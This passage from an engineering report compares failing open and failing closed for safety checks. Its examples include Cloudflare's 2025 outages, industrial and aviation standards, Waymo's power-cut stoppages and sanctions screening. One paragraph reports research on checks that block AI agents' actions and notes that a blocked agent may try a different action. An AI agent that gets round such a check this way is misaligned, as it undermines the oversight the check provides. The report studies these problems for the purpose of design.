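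The rule is least useful for catastrophic harm. Suppose a request could lead to an accident that costs $10 billion. With *r* at 0.8 and *c* at $0.05, failing closed is cheaper if more than about 1 in 160 billion requests causes such an accident. The service in the example would take more than 400 years to receive that many requests, so it could never measure whether its true rate was above that threshold. Because it uses averages, the rule also assumes that savings in ordinary months can make up for losses in bad ones, which isn't true for someone who has died or a company that one accident has bankrupted. For harms like these, a team has good reason to fail closed without applying the rule. Where stopping could also kill someone, as with a ventilator, the designer has to pay for a fail-operational system instead.

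The deployer bears most of *c*, but a stranger may suffer *h*, so a deployer that counts only its own losses will choose to fail open too often. Courts can counter this by making the deployer pay for the harm, and some judge negligence by the Hand formula, which is a similar comparison.

Refusals also change what people and AI agents do next. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied checks that approve or block an agent's actions before it takes them. If the agent proposes the same actions whatever the check does, the trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones can be calculated exactly. A check can meet any limit on missed harm by blocking everything, so a safety target can't settle the choice without some measure of what is lost by blocking. But a blocked agent may try a different action, and Ray shows that records made with the check switched off then may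 not predict the results with it switched on. Human users may also react to a refusal by trying again. Someone who gets an error message may press "send" five more times, leaving the deployer with six refusals and a heavier load instead of one lost request.

So the rule works best for frequent, modest harms that a deployer can count, such as spam, petty fraud and rude replies. Even there, it is mainly useful for showing which number the decision depends on. If every plausible value of *p* leads to the same decision, the team doesn't need to agree on one.

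### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and screens it for attacks and bots. In late 2025, two faults in its security tools took large parts of the web offline. The company published unusually detailed accounts of both faults, then changed its policy on what its checks should do when they fail.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) traces the longer outage to the machine-learning classifier that scores each visitor as human or bot. A database query runs every five minutes to rebuild the file that lists the traits, or "features", the classifier examines. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it accepted at most 200. The duplicates pushed the new file over that limit. The newer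 version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software had no code to handle an oversized file, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring business, listed X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected services.

Engineers took a long time to find the cause. They were updating the database in stages, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database the query had used. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also happened to go down, and staff suspected an attack. They replaced the bad file at about 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

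The older version of the software read the same bad file and kept running, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that didn't use the scores were unaffected, but those set up to have Cloudflare block bots also blocked large numbers of real people. For customers who relied on the check, this was closer to failing closed, even though the older software would have appeared to fail open on a chart of error messages.

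Other Cloudflare products failed differently during the same hours. Its access-control service refused most new logins and kept those users out of the applications behind it, as a login check should when it can't verify someone. The company's email filter lost one source of information about senders and kept running with less accurate spam detection. Turnstile, a test that keeps bots out of login pages, failed to load, so many customers couldn't log in to the control panel where they could have changed their settings. Cloudflare acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan it published a month later, that security controls had also kept its own staff from tools they needed to fix both outages.

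As Cloudflare (2025) explained in *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*, the December outage began when engineers adjusted its firewall to protect customers from attacks on a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used set of web-building tools. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the adjustment, so they turned it off with a kill switch, which quickly disables a misbehaving rule. They had used the switch many times, but never on that type of rule. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but other code then looked for the rule's results, found nothing and crashed. For about 25 minutes, websites accounting for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors. TechInformed reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai were among them. The testing tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so continuing without it would not have harmed them.

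In the December case, an outage coincided with a higher risk of harmful traffic. The crash resulted from a hurried change that engineers made to address a new flaw, not from an attack, but attackers learned of the flaw that same week. If the firewall had failed open, it would have left websites exposed at a particularly bad time. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes such emergency fixes as a trade between security risk and reliability risk.

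After December, Cloudflare said that it had "incorrectly applied" logic that dropped requests after an error, and that it would replace this logic across its critical systems. If a file was corrupt, the software would return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it, and some services would probably let customers choose. The policy was more selective by May 2026, when Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work. Its systems now use the last good configuration if they can, which the company calls "fail stale". If they can't, each system fails open or closed according to a review of its case. The bot classifier, for example, would go back to its old file, or fail open if that file were missing.

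Failing open is probably the right choice for a bot classifier, because one extra bot usually does a website little harm, while an error page blocks every visitor. But Cloudflare has much better information about the outages than about the harm from failing open. Its reports time the outages to the minute but don't estimate how much damage unscored traffic would have done. The case for failing open would also be weaker for a firewall in the week of the React flaw, when a single malicious request might have let an attacker take over a server.

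### Designs between open and closed

"Fail stale" is one of several alternatives to running unchecked or stopping. Each has a drawback, and each needs a final setting in case the design itself fails.

Returning to the last working configuration takes little effort and suits failures that follow a bad update. The software tests each new file before using it and keeps the old one. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) applies this method to a mobile phone network in which a language model helps plan how to share out capacity. If the model doesn't answer in time, the network keeps using the last plan that passed validation and logs the event for an operator. However, the old version gets out of date. A week-old blocklist won't include scams that have appeared since, and a plan made for quiet traffic may work badly at a busy hour. An old configuration also doesn't help when the server running the classifier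 has lost power.

A deployer can reuse old verdicts in much the same way. A post on tianpan.co recommends storing each verdict for a short time and reusing it if the identical message arrives during an outage. According to the post, this should cover a substantial share of traffic. That seems likely for a service where people press the same few buttons, but much less likely for open conversation, where few messages are identical.

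A backup classifier takes over when the main one fails. It is usually smaller and less accurate, so it lets more harmful messages through, refuses more harmless ones, or both. Suppose that, in the example with 30,000 requests during outages, a backup catches 70 per cent of the harmful requests that the main classifier would have caught, wrongly refuses 2 per cent of harmless ones, and costs $500 a month to run. Then 0.72 harmful requests get through instead of 2.4, and wrong refusals cost about $30. Failing open is cheapest if each harmful request does less than about $315 of damage, failing closed is cheapest above about $1,350, and the backup is cheapest in between.

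That calculation assumes that the switch to the backup works. Brooker (2019), in *When Redundancy Actually Helps*, warns from experience as an engineer at Amazon Web Services that redundancy can do more harm than good. A backup requires extra code to detect the failure, redirect the traffic and switch back afterwards, and any of that code can fail. Because this code rarely runs, its faults are easy to miss. Cloudflare's kill switch had such a fault for years. A team can reduce this risk by sending the backup a small share of ordinary traffic every day.

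A fail-soft design switches off only what the failed check protects. If the appliance shop's chatbot loses its output filter, it can stop writing free-form replies and offer prewritten answers about opening hours and returns. If it loses the classifier for uploaded files, it can refuse uploads and keep chatting. Customers lose less than they would if the whole chatbot shut down. This design takes more work in advance, because each feature needs its own switch and someone has to write and maintain the reduced version. The team also has to be right about what the check protects. Switching off image uploads doesn't help if users can type the same harmful request into the chat box.

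Holding output for later review suits work that can wait. A system that drafts marketing emails can queue them when its check fails, then release them once the check has recovered and passed them. This doesn't suit live chat, where customers expect a prompt reply. Human review of the backlog is also slow. At 30 seconds each, the 30,000 requests in the example would take 250 hours to read. An automatic recheck is much faster, but the backlog can overload the recovering system. During the November outage, Cloudflare's control panel went down again because a backlog of login attempts and retries arrived all at once.

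A weaker version of this design delivers the reply immediately and checks it afterwards. Strictly, this version fails open but keeps a record. It doesn't prevent the 2.4 harmful replies in the example, but the deployer can find them, warn the people who received them and measure *p* for the next time it uses the rule.

The last design fails closed but always permits a few emergency actions. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, propose it for robots that take their plans from a language model. An authorisation check compares every action with a mission that the operator has signed. If the check breaks down or can't confirm that an action is allowed, the robot doesn't perform it. A robot that could do nothing at all might be dangerous, however, so a separate policy can authorise a short list of actions in advance:

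- stop moving
- release a dangerous force
- return to a marked safe position
- ask a person for help

Each action has narrow conditions. The paper also warns against letting the robot carry out the language model's raw instruction when the program that should authorise it has crashed.

The hard part of this design is writing the emergency list. Releasing force frees a trapped hand, but it may also drop a heavy load on someone's foot, and a robot that stops in a doorway could block an escape route. Chepuri and Srivastava's experiments tested whether the check blocked unauthorised actions, so they don't show how well an emergency list works. The idea also applies easily to software. A bank's assistant whose checks have failed could refuse every payment but still freeze a stolen card, since a customer can reverse a mistaken freeze with a phone call.

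### Two classifiers that fail together

A backup classifier helps only if it is working when the main one isn't. If each is down 0.1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both are down one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001), which is less than three seconds a month. AWS uses the same calculation to show that two independent components with 99.9 per cent availability give 99.9999 per cent availability.

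Real components share causes of failure. Two classifiers may run in the same data centre, use the same expired password, or receive the same faulty update. Safety engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. The model splits each component's failures into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from causes that bring down every copy at once, and the rest happen independently. If each classifier is down for a fraction *q* of the time, then approximately:

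```
both down  =  ((1 − β) × q)²  +  β × q
```

With *q* at 0.001 and β at 10 per cent, the independent part is 0.0009 squared, or 0.00000081, and the shared part is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001. They add up to about 1 in 10,000, so the pair is available 99.99 per cent of the time instead of 99.9999. The pair is unavailable a tenth as often as one classifier, but about a hundred times as often as you would expect from multiplying *q* by itself.

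| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Time with both classifiers down | In a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 per cent | About 1 in 91,000 | 28 seconds |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 10,000 | 4 minutes 21 seconds |
| 50 per cent | About 1 in 2,000 | 21 minutes 37 seconds |

When β is 10 per cent, shared causes account for more than 99 per cent of the time that both classifiers are down. Adding a third classifier, either as another spare or to vote with the other two on each message, barely helps because the model assumes that a shared cause brings down all three. Making the classifiers less alike helps much more, since halving β roughly halves the time with no check.

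More frequent testing helps too, if the failures are silent. For two components that can fail without anyone noticing until the next test, Rausand and Lundteigen give this approximation, in which λ is how often each one fails and τ is the time between tests:

```
both down  ≈  ((1 − β) × λ × τ)² / 3  +  (β × λ × τ) / 2
```

Suppose each classifier fails silently once in 500 weeks, and staff test both every week. A failure lasts half a week on average before a test finds it, so each classifier is down for about 1/1,000 of the time, as before. With β at 10 per cent, both are down at once for about 1/10,000 of the time. If staff test every day instead, that falls to about 1/70,000 without any new equipment.

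β has no established value for AI classifiers. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and the devices that act on their signals, such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that its scores seem arbitrary. Two classifiers from one vendor, on one cloud service and behind one piece of calling code, could easily share more of their failures than two pressure sensors do. *The Calculus of Service Availability* describes the same problem with copies of a database. Three copies, each available 99.9 per cent of the time, would in theory reach nine 9s of availability together, but their failures are always correlated to some degree, so real systems come nowhere near nine 9s.

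To estimate β, a team can start by listing what the two classifiers share. Rausand and Lundteigen's examples include design, software, staff, procedures, location and connections to other systems. Obvious differences don't always prevent shared failures. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant in which backup pumps driven by electric motors and by a steam turbine both failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. Separation seems to help, though. In a preliminary review of 341 shared-cause failures recorded between 1989 and 2021, the NRC found that only about 10 per cent involved similar components in different reactor units.

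In November, both versions of Cloudflare's traffic software went wrong because they read the same bad file. In December, the fault was in old code that engineers had rewritten in another programming language for the newer version, and the newer version kept working. A deployer that wants a useful backup classifier should therefore give it separate servers, passwords and update schedules, as well as a different model.

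Even with a good backup, both classifiers will sometimes be down at once. If that happens for 1 in 10,000 requests, the service with 30 million requests a month would receive about 3,000 of them with no working check. The break-even harm for those requests is still $625, because the rule compares costs per request, unless whatever took down both classifiers also changes who is sending the requests. The backup leaves the deployer with less at stake, but the deployer still has to choose whether to fail open or closed.

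## What standards for machines, plants and vehicles require

Engineers who build chemical plants, trains and aircraft first decide on the machine's safe state, and then make each safety control fail towards it. They rarely begin by comparing the consequences of failing open and failing closed. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, reflects this order in its definition of a safety function, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) quotes as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" with respect to a specific hazardous event. Engineers can decide how a boiler's pressure cut-out should fail only after they have identified the event (the boiler bursts) and the safe state (the burner is off).

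### Where stopping is safe

Oil refineries and chemical plants commonly follow IEC 61511, which applies IEC 61508 to the process industries. A typical shutdown circuit has a pressure sensor, a small computer and a valve on the fuel line. Normally, the computer sends current to a magnetic pilot valve, which lets compressed air hold the fuel valve open against a spring. If the pressure gets too high, the computer cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring shuts off the fuel. A cut cable, a dead power supply or a burst air hose has the same effect. Engineers call this design "de-energise to trip". It stops the process after a loss of power even if no software detects the fault.

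Some safety controls need power to act, because acting by mistake would be dangerous. A system that floods a room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire usually works this way, since it could suffocate people if a power cut set it off. IEC 61511 allows such designs but requires the plant to detect a loss of power or a broken circuit.

Railway signals also use the loss of a current as the command to stop. A weak current runs through the rails of each stretch of track and holds up a relay, and the signal can show green only while the relay is up. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles short-circuit the rails, the relay drops and the signal turns red. A broken rail or a flat battery usually drops the relay too, so trains stop even though the track is empty. Engineers call this a right-side failure. A wrong-side failure leaves the signal green when it should be red. The design doesn't protect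 against current from the wrong place. Near Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a loose wire fed current to a relay that should have dropped, so the signal didn't turn red behind a stationary train, and 35 people died in the collision.

In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and a power cut lets the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. Criterion 23 of the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the protection system that triggers such a shutdown to fail into a safe state or another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable. This applies if the system is disconnected, loses power or compressed air, or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or radiation.

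A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because the fuel keeps giving off heat for a long time. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore refers to the ability to shut down a reactor "and maintain it in a safe shutdown condition". At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling and three of them melted down. Inserting the control rods takes no power, but those reactors' cooling systems had to keep running, so they needed a fail-operational design.

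### Doors that must open and doors that must shut

An ordinary office building also needs both designs. Its exit locks release in a power cut so that people can get out. It may also have a corridor fire door that an electromagnet holds open for convenience. When the alarm sounds or the power fails, the magnet releases the door and a closer swings it shut to hold back smoke. People can still push through the fire door because it isn't locked.

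A door to a staircase may be both a way out and a fire barrier, and it can hold back a fire reliably only if it stays latched. An electric strike is the part of the door frame that holds the latch. If the strike released the latch in a power cut, the pressure of a fire could push the door open. US fire-door rules therefore require electric strikes on fire doors to fail secure. People can still get out by using the inside handle, which works mechanically.

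### Faults that stay hidden until a test

A spring can deal with a loss of power but not with a valve that has rusted open. Nobody notices that fault until the plant needs the valve or somebody tests it. Safety engineers estimate the risk from such silent failures with a short formula:

```
average probability of failure on demand  ≈  λ × T / 2
```

Here λ (lambda) is the rate of undetected dangerous failures, and *T* is the time between tests. Just after a test, the control is known to work. The chance that it has since failed grows steadily to about λ × *T* by the next test, so the average over the period is half of that. Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for two classifiers, in the previous section, contains the same expression for the failures the classifiers share.

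Suppose a valve has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The average probability that it won't close in an emergency is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044 (1 in 228).

IEC 61508 sorts such figures into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A function that has to remove more risk needs a higher level. The standard uses one scale for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year and another for functions in frequent or constant use.

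| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Frequently or constantly needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

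The valve's figure of 0.0044 falls within SIL 2. Testing the valve monthly would lower the figure to about 0.0004, which is in the SIL 3 range, while testing it every five years would raise it to about 0.022, which is in the SIL 1 range. The SIL applies to the whole safety function, so an engineer has to add the figures for the sensor and the computer to the valve's.

To qualify for a safety integrity level, a system must meet IEC 61508's requirements for redundancy and for how engineers design and check it, as well as the calculated failure target. The standard has these other requirements because the formula covers only random failures such as wear, not programming mistakes that are there from the first day. The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault, which is optimistic if staff check that a valve moves but not that it seals.

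### Voting between sensors

A false alarm that shuts down a chemical plant creates danger as well as lost production, because restarting a plant is hazardous. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while workers were restarting a unit. Designers therefore want to limit both missed emergencies and needless shutdowns. They can install several sensors and choose how many must signal an emergency before the plant shuts down.

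The table below assumes that each sensor is tested once a year and has the same undetected failure rate as the valve. It also assumes that each sensor gives a false alarm once in ten years, that staff repair it within 24 hours, and that all failures are independent.

| Rule | The plant stops if | Chance of missing an emergency | Needless shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | It gives the alarm | 1 in 228 | Once in 10 years |
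| One out of two | Either gives the alarm | 1 in 39,000 | Once in 5 years |
| Two out of two | Both give the alarm | 1 in 114 | Once in 18,000 years |
| Two out of three | Any two give the alarm | 1 in 13,000 | Once in 6,000 years |

With one out of two, a single working sensor can stop the plant, but so can a single false alarm. With two out of two, one dead sensor can prevent a shutdown. Two out of three tolerates either one dead sensor or one false alarm, so it is common where missed emergencies and needless shutdowns are both serious. If shared causes account for 10 per cent of the dangerous failures, however, the chance of missing an emergency rises to about 1 in 2,200 for one out of two and 1 in 2,000 for two out of three. Adding the third sensor then prevents most needless shutdowns while only slightly increasing the chance of missing an emergency.

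The designer still has to decide how to count a sensor that the system has identified as broken. In a two-out-of-three group, either remaining sensor can stop the plant if the broken one counts as an alarm, but both must signal an alarm if it counts as "no alarm". This is again the choice between failing closed and failing open, but it matters much less because two sensors are still working. A deployer with three safety classifiers has to make the same choice when one times out.

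### Where stopping is dangerous

An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational. Under US and European rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one per billion flight hours. To meet this standard, Boeing gave its 777 three main flight computers, each with three different processors, so that one design fault is less likely to disable them all.

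Software in an Airbus airliner normally stops the pilot from tilting the aircraft too far or flying too slowly. If enough sensors or computers fail, some or all of these limits switch off and the pilot is left with simpler controls. The limits fail open so that the pilot can keep basic control of the aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, but it relied on one sensor at a time. False readings made it push the nose down repeatedly in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and doesn't activate MCAS if they disagree. Boeing moved towards this two-out-of-two voting because missing a real stall warning was less dangerous than acting on a false one.

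Medical devices need a safe state that suits the patient. For intensive-care ventilators, the international standard requires a battery and an alarm for loss of power. Hospitals also keep a hand-squeezed bag nearby in case the whole machine fails. Choosing a safe state is harder for an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein. A faulty pump delivering a strong opioid should generally stop and sound an alarm, because an overdose can stop the patient's breathing. But if the drug is holding up the patient's blood pressure, stopping it could be fatal within minutes. Hospitals may use the same model of pump for both drugs. The manufacturer can prevent uncontrolled flow and provide an alarm, but hospital staff need a second pump ready for drugs that can't be interrupted.

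Cars fall between these cases. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, describes a safe state as one without an unreasonable level of risk, so a moving car can be in a safe state. The standard also requires the car to detect a fault and respond before the fault can cause harm. For a steering fault at motorway speed, the time available may be a fraction of a second.

UN Regulation 157 has more specific rules for cars that keep themselves in a lane while the driver does something else. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver hasn't responded after at least 10 seconds, the car begins a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 9 seconds and 163 metres. Some risk remains,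 because a car standing in a motorway lane is still in danger from the traffic behind it.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis there treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some added to the traffic jams while they waited for replies.

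City officials described worse effects at a hearing in March 2026. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. At least three cars obstructed emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of fire crews called to two fires, one of them the substation fire. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. A state law already due to take effect in July 2026 would require companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

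Sources disagree on how many cars stopped. SFCTA and KQED both reported more than 1,500 stopped cars, whereas Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Wang's version is more likely, because one car can stop several times and 1,500 cars would be half of Waymo's nationwide fleet of roughly 3,000. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't work out the total delay.

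It is also unclear who decided to clear the streets. Waymo wrote that it paused the service as officials urged residents to stay off the roads. According to The San Francisco Standard (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company and asked it to remove the cars immediately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), thought the cars' software had not failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right for a single car, since stopping and requesting help is sensible when the software can't determine what to do. But the design works only if few cars need help at the same time. Waymo told the hearing that it had 70 remote operators. Suppose each request takes an operator one minute and 200 requests arrive every minute. After ten minutes, 1,300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait nearly 19 minutes. Waymo has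 not published the real rates, but any fixed number of operators can handle only a limited number of requests per minute.

The stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. A state that is safe for one car may therefore be dangerous when the whole fleet enters it. A company whose chatbot hands customers to staff when a safety check fails has a similar problem if the check fails for every customer at once.

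Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of stops. The company told the hearing that it could now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so cars at dark junctions don't need to contact a remote worker. This removes a human check under the conditions that overloaded it, which brings the design closer to failing open. That may well be safer, but the 7,000 crossings don't show how safely the cars cross without confirmation, because a remote worker had confirmed an unknown number of them.

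### What current documents require of AI

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from six other countries published advice titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment such as dams, factories and water systems. The advice says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they may be unreliable and can make up information.

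For other uses of AI, CISA recommends that operators be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. It advises them to set thresholds for making that switch, plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, and limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand, which would make the manual fallback unusable. The guidance is voluntary. Its warning about safety decisions concerns AI "such as LLMs", and it mentions, without objection, small predictive models in industrial controllers that help maintain a known safe state.

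The international standards bodies have gone into more detail but have not settled the matter. ISO/IEC's 2024 report notes that mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. Engineers normally check a safety function against a specification, but a learned model gets its behaviour from data, and a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour they tested. Possible remedies in the report include a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits and a mechanism for switching away from the AI. As a technical report, it gives information but doesn't set requirements.

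A planned series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide those requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says gaps in the existing standards make it hard for industries to adopt AI in safety-critical systems. Engineers would use the first part of the series alongside the standards they already follow, according to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, adds guidance on AI but leaves the core technical requirements unchanged.

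Carmakers have a more developed document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It covers AI that performs a driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. It says that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Each manufacturer instead has to build an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the AI in its particular vehicle is safe enough. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

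This approach requires a target for the argument to meet. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error limits for the AI component. It argues that nobody has those limits for cars that let the driver stop watching the road.

Another approach is to use a simpler component to keep the vehicle safe. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component that is hard to verify with a monitor that engineers can verify, which moves the vehicle to a safe state if the AI misbehaves. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and the paper suggests that a monitor built to level B could guard an AI component with a level D safety requirement. Level B looks too low, because although ISO 26262 lets designers split a D requirement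 between two independent parts, if one part is built to B, the other must also meet B. If nobody can verify the AI to that level, the monitor has to meet D by itself.

None of these documents generally accepts a learned classifier as the sole safety function. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest, since it covers AI as a safety mechanism and leaves a manufacturer free to argue that a classifier is enough on its own. Driverless taxis, however, already depend on learned models to recognise pedestrians, because no simple device can.

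AI's error rates help to explain the caution. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, compares the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the hazard rates that SILs allow. It says that railways don't currently use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track when lives are at stake. Accuracy is measured per decision and hazard rates per hour, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if every error was dangerous, a detector with 99 per cent accuracy that made only one decision an hour would have a hazard rate of 0.01 per hour, a million times the upper limit for SIL 4.

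A chatbot's classifier does no better on this scale. The service with 30 million requests a month, of which 1 in 10,000 are harmful, receives about four harmful requests an hour. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of them misses one about every five hours, even if it never breaks down. That is roughly 20,000 times the rate allowed for SIL 1. Most harmful chat messages do far less damage than an explosion, so a deployer may reasonably accept this for ordinary conversation. But the same classifier would not be acceptable as the only thing preventing a serious accident. For actions that could cause one, the deployer needs a simpler control that doesn't depend on the classifier, much as the appliance shop's £100 limit caps a refund whatever the chatbot decides.

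## What the rules for finance, online services and AI systems require

Standards for plants and vehicles require engineers to decide what a system should do when it fails. Most rules for brokers, banks and online services instead specify a result, such as keeping money away from people under sanctions. The company has to work out what its software should do while a required check is down, and the answer often depends on whether the company can be punished for missing the check or only for the harm that follows.

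### Orders sent to a stock exchange

A broker with direct access to a stock exchange can send thousands of orders before a person has reviewed any of them. In 2010 the US securities regulator, the SEC, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", which requires these brokers to check each order automatically before sending it, both against credit and capital limits and for prices, sizes or duplicates that suggest a mistake.

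The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to design their controls to "prevent the entry of orders unless there has been compliance" with the regulatory requirements that apply before an order is entered. The rule doesn't name a failure mode, but a broker can't know whether an unchecked order complies, so it should hold its orders while the checks are down, which amounts to failing closed. However, the controls only have to be "reasonably designed", so a broker whose sound design failed because of an unforeseeable fault may have complied even if a bad order reached the market.

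The broker is responsible for the checks, even if another company wrote them. SEC staff guidance repeats the rule's requirement that, with limited exceptions, the broker keep them under its "direct and exclusive control". JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* explains that a broker may use another company's software for the checks but must investigate it rather than rely on the vendor's word. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists as a common finding that firms didn't understand how their vendors' controls operate. Under a similar rule for AI, a deployer that rented a safety classifier would be at fault for not knowing that the classifier failed open.

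Knight Capital, a large US stock trader, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. On 1 August 2012 it was introducing new order-routing code, which a technician had copied to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using years before, and a setting meant for the new code activated it. A counter had originally stopped the function once it had traded enough shares, but in 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting the function, so it no longer stopped. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes.

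Knight's unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million position limit that might have helped, but nobody had connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm built up positions worth several billion dollars and lost over $460 million. The SEC also found that a Knight system had sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error before trading opened, and that nobody acted on them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, but the SEC still treated them as a missed opportunity.

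Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of its trading loss. The penalty was probably a weaker incentive than the trading loss, because Knight controlled the checks and also lost the money when they failed.

### Screening for people under sanctions

Sanctions laws forbid businesses from dealing with the people and companies on official lists. In the US, and in the UK since June 2022, the authorities can impose a civil penalty on a business that paid a listed person without knowing it. This is called strict liability, or liability without fault.

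These laws specify only a result, so a bank whose screening software is down could keep processing payments without breaching sanctions, provided that none of the money reached a listed person. If any did, the outage would be no defence, although the authorities may reduce the penalty for a business that has good controls and reports its own breach. A cautious bank therefore holds its payments until the software is working again.

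A check that runs but misses a match can create the same liability. In 2019 Apple agreed to pay the US Treasury $466,912 over its dealings with a Slovenian app developer on the sanctions list. Apple had recorded the company as "SIS DOO", but it was listed as "SIS d.o.o.", and the screening tool failed to match the two. The classifier code that lets a message through because the verdict has a capital H fails in a similar way.

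A silent failure at Starling Bank lasted much longer. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that from 2017 the bank's automated system had compared customers with only a fraction of the sanctions list. Starling noticed in January 2023, after growing from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million. Testing the system with twenty names chosen at random from the list would probably have exposed the fault. If the system had covered half the list, the chance of it covering all twenty names would have been about one in a million.

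The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) fined Starling £28,959,426, reduced from £40,959,426 because the bank settled early. The fine covered both the screening fault and Starling's opening of more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after it had agreed to stop. The FCA penalised the bank for poor systems and for breaking that agreement, not on the basis of strict liability. A bank can therefore be liable for bad controls even if no prohibited payment got through. Under strict liability, it can also be liable for a prohibited payment despite good controls.

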